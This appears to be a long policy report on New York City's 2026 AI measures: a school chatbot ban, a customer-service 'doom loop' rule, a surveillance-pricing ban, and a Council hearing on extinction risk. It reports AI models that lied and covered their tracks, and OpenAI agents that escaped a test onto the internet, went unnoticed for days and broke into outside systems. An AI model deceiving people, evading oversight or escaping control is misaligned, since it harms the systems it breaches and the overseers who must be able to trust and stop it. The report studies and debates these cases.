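Of the officials quoted in the mayor's announcement, only Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon defended the policy by pointing to the danger of losing control of AI. She cited reports of models that lied, cheated and covered their tracks. Those reports are alarming, but they offer little evidence about whether a reading tutor helps a second grader. The ban can be good policy even if powerful AI stays under human control.

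### The first months

Most pupils returned on September 10, eight days after the announcement. The city had not yet published the list of 38 programs and had refused to release the results of its survey of AI use in schools. Samuels admitted that schools might have other AI tools, because companies keep adding AI to existing products. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) thought it would be very difficult to keep the technology out.

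When reporters asked about enforcement, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, objected that this left individual educators to work out "after the fact" whether their software was legal. He wanted the city to deal with software before it reached schools. The city has partly done this by requiring an extra review of requests for software costing less than $25,000, which principals can usually buy directly, although officials warned that the reviews would take time.

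Mamdani had said that the new purchasing standards would cover whether a product helps pupils learn. In late November, the department's policy page still described a review that covered only privacy and security, with checks on bias and teaching value to come later.

The ban mostly doesn't cover cheating at home. Samuels promised to work with schools on better ways to detect it and asked parents to help. Department officials want schools to treat it like plagiarism, but teachers told Gothamist that such cheating was widespread and hard to prove.

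Nobody appears to have published results on what pupils learned under the ban, and the city may not get reliable ones because of how it set up the year. Every elementary and middle school stopped at once, so there is no group of similar New York pupils who kept using AI to compare them with. The pilots involve only high school students, and schools apply to join. If the pilot classes do well, that could be because keener teachers applied. Choosing among the applicants by lottery would have allowed a much fairer comparison, but officials review each application. In late November, the department was still developing what it called a "limited evaluation plan".

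A coalition of students, teachers, parents, union representatives and others is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, before the results of that spring's state tests are available. In late November, the department said it was still forming the coalition. For younger pupils, the coalition's members will have to rely mostly on research from elsewhere and on what schools and families tell them.

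The ban may affect software companies sooner than it affects test scores. Hours after Mamdani's announcement, Los Angeles banned generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, and candidates for Chicago's school board were pledging a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The New York and Los Angeles bans together cover nearly a million pupils, which gives companies a good reason to sell a version of their software with the AI switched off.

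## How does the city govern AI used on customers, on workers and in its own offices?

The city could keep chatbots out of classrooms because it runs the schools. It has less control over how private companies use AI on their customers and workers, so it relies mostly on consumer protection law and labor rules such as minimum pay. City agencies also use AI, and by the summer of 2026 the city was behind schedule in setting up an office to check those AI tools.

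### Getting past the chatbot

On October 20, 2026, the morning after Mamdani's appearance at Webster Hall, DCWP proposed a rule against "doom loops", in which an automated agent keeps answering a customer without solving the problem and the customer has no way past it. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a close reading of the rule by Markus Brinsa, describes a public comment from someone trying to return a pharmacy's call about a prescription. The commenter would have settled for voicemail instead of a human, but had to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message.

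The rule would cover any company that does business in New York, wherever it is based, as Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. It applies to customer service in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communication. That includes old-fashioned phone menus, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

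Suppose an internet provider in Texas charges Elena, a customer in Queens, twice for the same month. When she opens its support chat, the company must tell her that she is dealing with a machine. She asks for a refund, and the chatbot sends her an article on how to read her bill. One useless answer probably doesn't break the rule, which applies to companies that do this repeatedly and unreasonably. If she gets the same article a third time, the company may be committing a "deceptive and unconscionable trade practice" under the rule.

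When Elena types "agent", that single step should put her in line for a person and show her an estimated wait. If nobody is working at that hour, or the line is unreasonably long, the company can instead choose one of seven alternatives: give her the hours when staff are available, a phone number, a live chat, a contact form, a number to text or an email address, or let her leave a message and ask for a callback. Elena's provider offers the callback, so it also has to tell her when to expect an answer. The next morning an employee calls and refuses the refund. The company has still complied, because the rule requires it to give Elena access to a person but doesn't require it to refund her $80.

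If the chat offers no way out, Elena can complain to DCWP. The department would presume that the company had broken the rule unless the company showed otherwise. Any fine would go to the city. Mamdani has also announced a bill, the POWER Act, that would let customers and workers seek relief from predatory businesses directly, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

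The rule requires companies to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" but sets no specific time limit for reaching a human, which leaves much open to dispute. By contrast, from January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

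California's law will almost certainly take effect before New York's proposed rule, which Mamdani's administration called the first of its kind in the country. In early December the city was still accepting public comments on the rule, with a deadline of December 18. A city rule normally can't take effect until 30 days after the agency publishes the final text, and Sam Levine, who heads DCWP, has also promised companies a transition period.

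### Would the fines work?

The proposed fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. How the city counts violations may matter more than these amounts. A company with a faulty phone menu would owe $525 if the menu counts as one violation, but $344,575 if it traps 100 customers and each counts separately.

Even then, a large company might find the fines worth paying. If it saves $7 each time a customer deals with a machine instead of an employee, a $3,500 fine cancels the savings from 500 customers. The company would still save money if the city fined it for fewer than one in 500 of those customers.

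Companies often judge a support bot by "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee, so a customer who gives up counts as a success. The draft rule would require businesses to compile two figures at least once a year, the number of conversations that ended without a transfer to a human and the number that involved someone who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure would include a customer who came back the next day, but not one who gave up for good. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the required logs also don't establish whether an employee then fixed the problem.

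The US Chamber of Commerce has made the clearest business objections, though it was writing about ten other AI bills before the City Council. Its testimony, Tomkowitz's *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), argues that broad definitions of "chatbot" could include ordinary customer service tools, which don't pose the same risks as frontier AI. It also argues that businesses can't estimate the cost of meeting standards that haven't been written yet.

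Both complaints could apply to the doom loop rule. The first is weak here, because the rule is about wasted time and refunds, and a customer can lose both to a phone menu that doesn't use AI. The second is stronger. A business can't easily tell whether a 40-minute wait is "unreasonably long", and a small shop can't afford a lawyer to interpret the rule. The seven alternatives help, since a shop with two employees can meet most of its duty by offering an email address, but they also give a large company a cheap way to keep customers off the phone.

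Without waiting for the rule, DCWP has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, over what the department calls junk fees, false advertising and a misleading AI chatbot. The suit fits Mamdani's argument that existing law can hold companies accountable for their AI, but the city may not win. Levine came to the city from the Federal Trade Commission. In November, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from a department with more money and staff.

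### A different price for every neighbor

In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, an essay for The Nation, Levine (2026) uses a 1902 boycott to explain why he worries about personalized prices. That spring, kosher butchers on the Lower East Side raised their meat from 12 to 18 cents a pound because a few meatpacking companies dominated the market. Fanny Levy and Sarah Edelson went door to door organizing a boycott, which grew to about 20,000 people, and within weeks the price had fallen to 14 cents. The women could organize because they all saw the same price. If a grocery app had shown each of them a different one, they wouldn't have known which price to protest.

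Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a shopper to decide what to charge. The data might include the shopper's location, credit, purchases or browsing history. To see why this appeals to a store, suppose a chicken costs the store $5, and three neighbors would pay at most $8, $11 and $15 for it.

| | Most she would pay | Best single price | Personalized price |
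|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbor | $8 | doesn't buy | $8 |
| Second neighbor | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| Third neighbor | $15 | $11 | $15 |
| Store's profit | | $12 | $19 |

If the store must charge everyone the same price, it does best at $11, selling two chickens for a profit of $12. At $8 it would sell three chickens but make only $9, and at $15 it would sell one and make $10. With enough data, the store can charge each neighbor the most she will pay and make $19.

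The first neighbor now gets a chicken, and economists often defend personalized prices because they can bring in customers who couldn't afford the single price. But $4 of the store's extra $7 comes from the third neighbor, who gets nothing for it. She isn't necessarily rich, and may accept the higher price because she has no car or needs the chicken before the Sabbath. No company knows anyone's limit this precisely, so real shoppers would still pay somewhat less than their limit.

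It is hard to tell how common surveillance pricing is, and many of the companies suspected of it deny using it. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) cites an investigation in which a television on Target's app cost $499 or $599 depending only on where the shopper was standing. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which more than 400 volunteers checked the same groceries on Instacart at the same time. Some saw prices as much as 23 percent higher than others did. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, without using personal data, and it ended the tests within weeks.

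The Instacart case is evidence both for and against Levine's view. As he feared, customers had been paying different prices without knowing it. But once a group compared prices, the company backed down, much as the butchers had. Discovering the differences was harder, though, because somebody had to recruit hundreds of volunteers, while Levy and Edelson could read the prices in a shop window.

Since November 2025, New York State has required many businesses to display a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't show what other customers paid.

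On November 12, 2026, the City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing outright, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Seattle's earlier ban covers only large grocers, while New York's covers every kind of retailer, online and in stores. DCWP could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation, and each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation, according to Berthiaume (2026) in *New York City bans surveillance pricing*. Small businesses can avoid a fine by promptly correcting the problem.

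These penalties are much heavier than those for doom loops. A retailer that overcharged 10,000 people by $4 each would gain $40,000 and risk $10 million in penalties. But DCWP has to find the violation first, and a shopper who sees only her own price has little reason to complain. The department would probably need the retailer's records to find it.

Discounts could also weaken the ban. The bill permits loyalty programs, student discounts and other rewards if they are "legitimate and transparent". In the chicken example, the store could post a price of $15 and send the first neighbor a $7 coupon and the second a $4 one. Everyone would then pay the same as under personalized pricing. DCWP and eventually the courts will decide whether such coupons are legitimate, and the value of the ban depends a good deal on their decision.

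Council Speaker Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, rejected objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). Mamdani praised the bill when it passed, and the privacy group EPIC urged him to sign it in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. He is very unlikely to block it, and it passed with 44 votes, more than the 34 needed to override a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to decide on a similar state bill.

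### A different wage for every worker

Companies can personalize pay as well as prices. A delivery app can track which trips each courier accepts and use that to set the pay it offers for the next one. The legal scholar Veena Dubal called this "algorithmic wage discrimination" in a 2023 article based largely on research among ride-hail drivers.

Suppose a company needs couriers for three identical trips, and the three available would accept no less than $5, $7 and $9. If it has to post a single rate, it must offer $9 and pays $27 in all. If it can privately offer each courier their minimum, it pays $21. The $6 it saves comes from the two couriers who would work for the least, quite possibly because they needed the money most. Each courier sees only their own offer, so none can easily complain about unequal pay.

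The Council's ban covers what people pay, not what they earn, so it doesn't help workers. The city's main protection for app-based delivery workers is a minimum pay rate that DCWP has enforced since December 2023. A minimum limits how much a company can gain from private offers. With a floor of $8 a trip, the company in the example would pay $8, $8 and $9, or $25 in total, and lose most of its savings. The city's real minimum is based on time instead of trips but has a similar effect.

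DCWP estimates that the minimum had raised couriers' pay by more than $2 billion by June 2026, according to Newsroom America. The department is assessing its own policy, though, and companies have found ways to adjust. Uber and DoorDash, for example, moved the tip request to after checkout, and tips fell. Still, a pay floor is easier for a courier to check than a ban on personalized pay, because she can compare her earnings with it without knowing how the algorithm works or what anyone else received.

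In January 2027, DCWP will also begin enforcing a law that bars delivery companies from deactivating a worker's app account without just cause or a genuine economic reason. The law is relevant to Levine's argument about organizing, because couriers will be more willing to compare their offers, or refuse bad ones together, if a company can't cut them off without explanation.

### The city's own bad chatbot

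City Hall had only recently got rid of its own chatbot when DCWP was preparing to police those run by others. The Adams administration launched the MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners find out which city rules applied to them. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that its confident answers included advice to break the law.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* gives several examples of the chatbot's wrong answers. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also said shops could refuse cash, although the city had outlawed that in 2020, and it failed to state the minimum wage correctly.

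Adams said the city would fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". Officials improved some answers, seem to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to use its responses as legal advice. With that warning, the city came close to admitting that the chatbot had failed, because its purpose was to explain the law and a shopkeeper who had to check every answer elsewhere had little reason to use it.

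Mamdani ended the chatbot to save money. At a press conference in January 2026 about a $12 billion budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested cutting it. The chatbot was gone by February 4.

Half a million dollars is about 0.004 percent of the $12 billion gap. Mamdani said it couldn't close the gap and offered it as an example of careless spending. It isn't clear that shutting down the chatbot saved even that much. The city couldn't recover the nearly $600,000 it had reportedly spent on the chatbot's foundations alone, and the running cost was unknown. The chatbot's wrong answers were a better reason to close it. An employer who followed its advice on tips would have broken the law and taken money that belonged to waiters.

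Under the doom loop rule, a business that repeatedly gives irrelevant or incorrect answers may be committing a violation. The rule is based on consumer protection law, so it wouldn't have applied to MyCity and gives no new rights to residents stuck in a city agency's phone menu.

### Building software in-house

Mamdani's alternative to outside contractors is the Public Interest Technology Crew, or PIT Crew, which he launched on July 13. Its five small teams of engineers, designers, researchers and other specialists build digital services with city agencies. A reporter at the launch put its budget at about $5.4 million, according to City Hall's transcript. The Rockefeller Foundation committed more than $2 million on top of that.

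The first team built a website for complaints under the city's "click-to-cancel" rule, which requires businesses to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start. The rule took effect on October 1, according to the City of New York's *Click to Cancel*. The team finished the site in ten weeks, which is very fast for government software.

At the launch, Mamdani defended the expense by comparing one team's share of the budget, a little over $1 million, with the $160 million a year that the rule should save New Yorkers. That comparison credits the website with all of the rule's savings, though many companies would presumably have changed their cancellation pages without the site once the rule was in force. But the site would pay for itself if it added only a small fraction of those savings, and DCWP can use the database of complaints to decide whom to investigate.

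The site does not depend on AI, which plays a small part in Mamdani's in-house technology program as a whole. Most of the AI in city government has come from outside that program, and agencies were using much of it before he took office.

### What the agencies use, and who checks it

For the past six years, city agencies have had to report the algorithmic tools they use, and the city publishes a list every year. McDonough found in July that the tools vary widely. The police use facial recognition and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. The child welfare agency has a tool that uses geographic and demographic data to help decide which cases to review. Residents can send a photo of a problem to 311, the city's help service, and Microsoft's AI matches it to the right kind of request.

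The Department of Environmental Protection has AI tools that help verify videos of idling cars and identify noisy mufflers from street cameras. The Department of Transportation is expanding a trial of AI sensors that analyze traffic. In the 2025 list, at least one agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails.

New Yorkers can learn from the list which tools exist, but they also need someone to judge whether the tools work and treat people fairly. In 2025, the City Council passed a law, sponsored by Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, that created an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to do that. The office is supposed to assess agencies' tools, take complaints from the public and make sure agencies fix problems. A companion law sponsored by Menin requires the office to set binding standards for privacy, fairness and transparency. These laws and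 related measures are known as the GUARD Act.

The city was supposed to open the office by June 2026. The budget included $1.4 million for six employees, about a quarter of what it set aside for the PIT Crew. In July, McDonough found no sign that the office existed, and City Hall wouldn't give details about its progress.

Supporters of wider use argue that AI can help an overstretched government do work it would otherwise do slowly or not at all. For example, software that filters out useless videos of idling cars gives inspectors more time to review the rest. A commission that Mamdani convened to review the city charter wrote in July that AI could free public servants from paperwork. The city's comptroller, Mark Levine, is enthusiastic about AI and thinks officials should try it themselves, partly so they can recognize its failures.

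Gutiérrez told McDonough that there hadn't been a good example of AI being "unapologetically helpful", that many of the tools were biased, and that the city should use AI only to supplement its employees. Julie Swoope of the New York City Democratic Socialists doesn't want a for-profit company standing between New Yorkers and their government, which is a reason to build tools in-house no matter how accurate commercial ones are.

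Gutiérrez may be too hard on the more modest tools. If the 311 app mistakes a pothole for a broken streetlight, the request goes to the wrong crew and someone forwards it. A child welfare tool that directs attention to the wrong family, or away from the right one, can do lasting harm, and the family may never learn that software was involved. The case for wider use is strongest where errors do little harm and are easy to notice. MyCity showed the danger between these two cases, because only someone who already knew the law could easily find its errors.

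City Hall told McDonough that it would use AI "only where it demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers", a stricter test than most governments set themselves. To meet it, the city would have to compare results with and without each tool, including the ones it inherited, and publish the findings. The missing office would have been the natural choice to do this.

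## Do warnings of extinction help or harm the case for regulation?

In October 2026, the City Council spent a day considering the possibility that AI could kill everyone. A few months earlier, the city had missed its deadline for opening an office to check its own algorithms. Some New Yorkers thought warnings of extinction had finally given politicians a reason to regulate the industry. Others, mostly on the left, thought the warnings were free advertising for AI companies and let politicians ignore people AI was already harming.

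### Ten hours at City Hall

Council Speaker Julie Menin called a Committee of the Whole, a hearing of all 51 members, for October 5, the Council's first since 2022. She invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported that none of the executives was likely to come, and none did. On September 28, the New York City Council announced that every company except SpaceXAI would send someone to testify under oath. The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026), but the company did not attend.

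The companies mostly chose policy staff. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google. Anthropic picked Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

Three former employees of AI companies gave the warnings. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had started the September alarm, said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that the other two, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, testified remotely under subpoena. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

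Turner's one-in-three figure is a personal judgment that nobody can check. The witnesses were more useful when they described what had happened at the companies. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code there and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Turner had sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for Google's deal with the Pentagon, and said Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them. People who left a company unhappily may remember such events unfairly, but a legislature with subpoena power can demand the records.

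Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Dwyer said "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called this "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Cahill said he had no precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk, and Menin called the lack of a figure "troubling at best" (BKReader, *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*).

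She was probably too hard on Dwyer, since the Council would have learned very little from an invented percentage. More usefully, Dwyer said OpenAI's position is that nobody should train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. If Kokotajlo is right that OpenAI's agents were loose for days before anyone there noticed, the obvious next question is what OpenAI's case for those agents was.

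Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would push back against the hardest, and why. In its account of the exchange, his office suggests that lawmakers should aim for the rule the companies least want (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). That doesn't follow, because the rule a company fights hardest may be a bad one. But the question was a good one to ask an industry that says it wants regulation, since it is easy to welcome rules in general.

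The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Many had no connection to the AI companies. Union leaders testified about the threat to workers, according to WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence ‘Threatens’ Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026). A lawyer from the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged the Council to deal with the harms AI was already doing to New Yorkers.

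SpaceXAI testified eleven days later, after Menin had said she would go to court. It sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, according to Norman-Diamond and Cirrone's *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (2026). In BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, Menin calls the testimony "simply unacceptable". Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, complained that the company could not answer basic questions, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

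### What the bills would do

Menin had announced ten AI bills ahead of the hearing. The main one would stop businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city until an outside party had validated it, and would require a "kill switch" that a person operates. Others would:

- pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay
- let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards allow someone to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its rules, and do harm with it
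- make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours
- make city agencies report how AI affects their workforce.

The package also covered concerns other than extinction. The Council discussed bills on deceptive deepfakes and the effect of algorithmic tools on jobs, as well as a bill from Council Member Carl Wilson that he said would give consumers more information about the safety of models.

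The main bill doesn't address the fear of losing control very well. It would apply when a company sells or deploys a system in New York, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. A kill switch would help if a company's own service misbehaved, but it would do little about an agent that had already copied itself onto other people's computers. The whistleblower bill may be more relevant, because employees are often the first to know about a failure. Its value would depend on the size of the fines, because a portion of a city fine may not persuade an engineer with millions of dollars in company stock to come forward.

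Menin used to run the city's consumer protection department, and she argued for the bills as a consumer regulator would. She told Gioino that the city regulates barber shops and nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. She also taught a course at Columbia University on what cities should do when the federal government fails to act, and called AI one of the greatest cases of that failure. She was probably ready to regulate AI before Coxon resigned, and his warnings gave her an audience.

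At the hearing, company representatives were open to some of the proposals, and Graham welcomed "smart regulation". By early December, the Council did not appear to have passed any of the ten. A city may also lack the legal power to enforce the broadest of them.

### "Listen to New Yorkers, not billionaires"

Some of the sharpest criticism of the hearing came from Mamdani's own political organization, the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). Its New York technology group, DSA Tech Action, published *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify. In it, the group complains that Menin gave technology executives "the spotlight on how to regulate their own technology" and then introduced weak bills. The group says New Yorkers don't need to imagine AI's future harms because "We are living them right now."

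The guide suggests topics such as facial recognition, electricity bills, sexual images made of people without their consent, software that monitors workers or screens résumés, and military targeting. The group also called a rally for the morning of the hearing. The announcement, New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026), blames a "media firestorm" for the hearing and says the Council already had bills before it that would protect people from "real harms, right now".

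The complaint about the spotlight is hard to reconcile with the group's own announcement, which says only Meta had sent a representative without the threat of a subpoena. Companies that wanted free publicity would hardly have needed threats, and SpaceXAI stayed away on October 5 despite a subpoena. But the group was right about who would get the attention. News reports from the day are mostly about the companies and their former researchers, so industry insiders dominated the public argument over the industry.

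The guide also says industry leaders had warned of extinction "in the distant future". The warnings that caused the controversy may be wrong, but they were about the next few years, and an Anthropic research leader had echoed Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of the guide's own topics, the threat to retirement savings from an AI bubble, is also a prediction, so the group seems to object less to predictions in general than to those that come from the companies.

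### How the criti-hype argument works

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its product and so helps to sell it. His targets included writers who accepted social media companies' boasts about how well they could manipulate people and then denounced the manipulation. Applied to extinction, the argument goes like this:

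1. An AI company needs investors and customers to believe that its product is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. A critic accepts this and objects only to the consequences. The machine that was going to cure cancer is now going to kill everyone, but it is a marvel either way.
3. People believe the critic more readily than they believe an advertisement, because the critic seems to have nothing to sell.
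4. Investors put in more money, and officials who feel out of their depth ask the companies how to regulate the marvel.
5. The resulting rules are for a machine that may never exist, and the faults of existing products get less attention.

Critics of AI sometimes repeat its makers' claims. In October 2025, the Democratic staff of a Senate committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, reported that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate relied partly on ChatGPT, which the staff had used to judge which jobs were vulnerable. The report was about unemployment, which suggests that people who warn only of ordinary harms can also fall into criti-hype.

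It is less clear that warnings of extinction bring in money. Anthropic was promoting the size of its market in the same season that its chief executive asked for a slowdown, which fits the argument. But OpenAI postponed its share sale to work on safety, which would be an odd choice if talk of danger attracted investors.

The history Gioino gives supports the point about officials. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate to regulate his industry. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private forums, which led to recommendations but no legislation. Two years later, Altman told the Senate that requiring companies to get official permission before releasing AI would be disastrous. In that period, warning of danger gave the companies access to lawmakers and did not lead to a law they disliked. Menin's hearing, by contrast, involved sworn witnesses, hostile questions and a bill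 that would require outside approval.

Even if every step of the argument were true, it would show only that a warning benefits the companies, not that the warning is false. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, the science writer Leigh Phillips replied to the skeptics that the hype and the danger are both real. A product can be both oversold and dangerous. In the 1920s, an American company sold radium dissolved in water as Radithor and promised that it would restore people's vigor. The promises were nonsense, and in 1932 one of its most loyal customers, the industrialist Eben Byers, died of radium poisoning. Someone who saw through the advertising and concluded that the bottles held nothing powerful would have been wrong.

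The comparison has a limit. Radium was dangerous whatever its seller claimed about vigor, but the risk of losing control of AI depends on how capable AI becomes, so if companies exaggerate its capabilities, they exaggerate the danger too. Some of the evidence, however, comes from outside the companies' marketing. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, they broke into other companies' systems, and Chen mentions later break-ins at several federal agencies. The victims had no reason to help advertise OpenAI's product. These incidents show that AI agents can already do some of what the warnings describe, though not that extinction is likely.

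Sanders, the country's best-known democratic socialist, had accepted both kinds of fear before the alarm of 2026. In late 2025, he publicly discussed the dangers with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who fears the technology could escape human control. In a Guardian essay that December, Sanders listed job losses, the growing power of billionaires and harm to democracy alongside the possibility that superintelligent machines would take control from people. He then called for a national moratorium on new data centers. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose district covers parts of Queens and the Bronx, proposed one in Congress that would last until lawmakers adopted safeguards.

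A moratorium like that lets people with different fears support one bill. A family worried about its electric bill and a researcher worried about extinction can both want fewer data centers for now. They would still have to agree on which safeguards must be in place before the moratorium ends.

### Does one fear push out another?

The city's comptroller, Mark Levine, likes AI more than most of these critics do, but he made the related complaint that the city shared the extreme fears about AI while neglecting the more ordinary disruption already under way. A 2023 editorial in Nature had made the general case under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

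Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this idea in a 2025 paper. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, in the United States and Britain, and recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. Others read headlines about effects it was already having, such as bias or misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various dangers.

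The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, so their concern about immediate harms had plenty of room to fall. With around 1,000 people in each group, an experiment would usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so if reading about extinction did reduce concern about bias, the effect was probably very small.

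But participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read a few headlines, which takes a minute or two, while New Yorkers had weeks of alarming news in September. The experiments also measured worry, but a city council needs time and staff as well to act. Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied surveys and social media posts from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that people paid less attention to climate change as the virus spread, but did not become less worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi's findings about the public therefore don't rule out Mark Levine's claim about City Hall.

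City Hall's handling of the office that should have been checking the city's own algorithms is good evidence of neglect. But the office was due to open by June 2026, before the employees' open letter and Coxon's resignation, so warnings of extinction can't have distracted officials from it. Small budgets and slow hiring are more likely causes.

The weeks after the hearing also suggest that warnings of extinction don't crowd out action on ordinary harms. Fifteen days later, the city proposed its rule on customer-service chatbots. In November, the Council passed Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, one of the harms that the DSA guide had told people to testify about. Kim quotes her calling such pricing an "insidious and predatory corporate practice". The hearing on extinction evidently didn't stop her from getting a law on grocery prices passed the same autumn. We can't tell whether she would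 have done more about ordinary harms without the hearing, and surveillance pricing already had some momentum because Albany had passed a similar ban in June.

National polls give little sign that extinction warnings increase support for regulation, since about as many Americans wanted slower AI development before September's alarm as after it. The warnings seem to have had more effect on officials. They helped fill the Council chamber for ten hours and brought the companies there to answer questions under oath, which concern about surveillance pricing alone would probably not have done.

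Warnings of extinction could also do harm in a way the DSA guide doesn't mention. If a government hears that a machine will be powerful enough to end humanity, it may decide that it must build the machine before its enemies do. Kokotajlo faced this argument at the hearing, and replied that Americans should not let their own companies endanger them even if China might later do the same. That is a good reply if a slower America would make everyone safer for a while, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the first country to build the machine will be able to control it.

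### Where Mamdani stands

Mamdani does not appear to have taken a public position on the criti-hype argument or on his party colleagues' complaint about the hearing. His other remarks put him partly on each side. His complaint about the words "mythical" and "divine" shows that he shares the critics' suspicion that companies use the mystery of AI to make people defer to them. He also said that humanistic concerns are being pushed aside, but he blamed talk of an arms race with China rather than fear of extinction.

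Yet in September he called the news about AI "incredibly alarming", and the DSA announcement called it a media firestorm. On that point he sounds more like Phillips, who thinks people can distrust the companies and still take the danger seriously. He has not gone as far as Sanders, who has said outright that people might lose control of superintelligent machines.

The harms Mamdani has described in detail, to schoolchildren, customers and people paying electric bills, are much closer to the DSA's list than to Coxon's testimony. They are also the harms a mayor can do the most about, so his priorities are weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

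## What can a city do about AI, and what can it not?

New York City has the most control over AI when it acts as an owner, an employer or a customer. It runs the schools, so it could keep chatbots away from younger pupils. It decides how its roughly 300,000 employees, including the officers of the country's largest police force, may use AI. It also spends tens of billions of dollars a year on goods and services, and can refuse to buy any product it doesn't trust.

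To use its buying power well, the city has to know which AI tools its agencies already have. City & State (2026) reported in August on a state audit that criticized the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list documented a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more AI.

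The law also limits what a government can do with its contracts. In 2000, the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that steered state contracts away from companies doing business in Burma, because Congress had already set a policy on Burma. New York City can require the software it buys to be safe. But if Congress passed a law on frontier AI, the city might not be able to use its contracts to punish a company for how it trains models the city isn't buying.

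The city also writes its own zoning rules, so it could keep large data centers out. But land and electricity in New York cost too much for the enormous data centers that train frontier models, so this power matters less there than in most places, especially upstate towns with cheap electricity and empty land.

The city can regulate how private companies treat customers and workers, as it has proposed to do with customer-service chatbots. Its longest-running attempt to regulate private AI, a law on hiring software, has had poor results.

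### The law on hiring software

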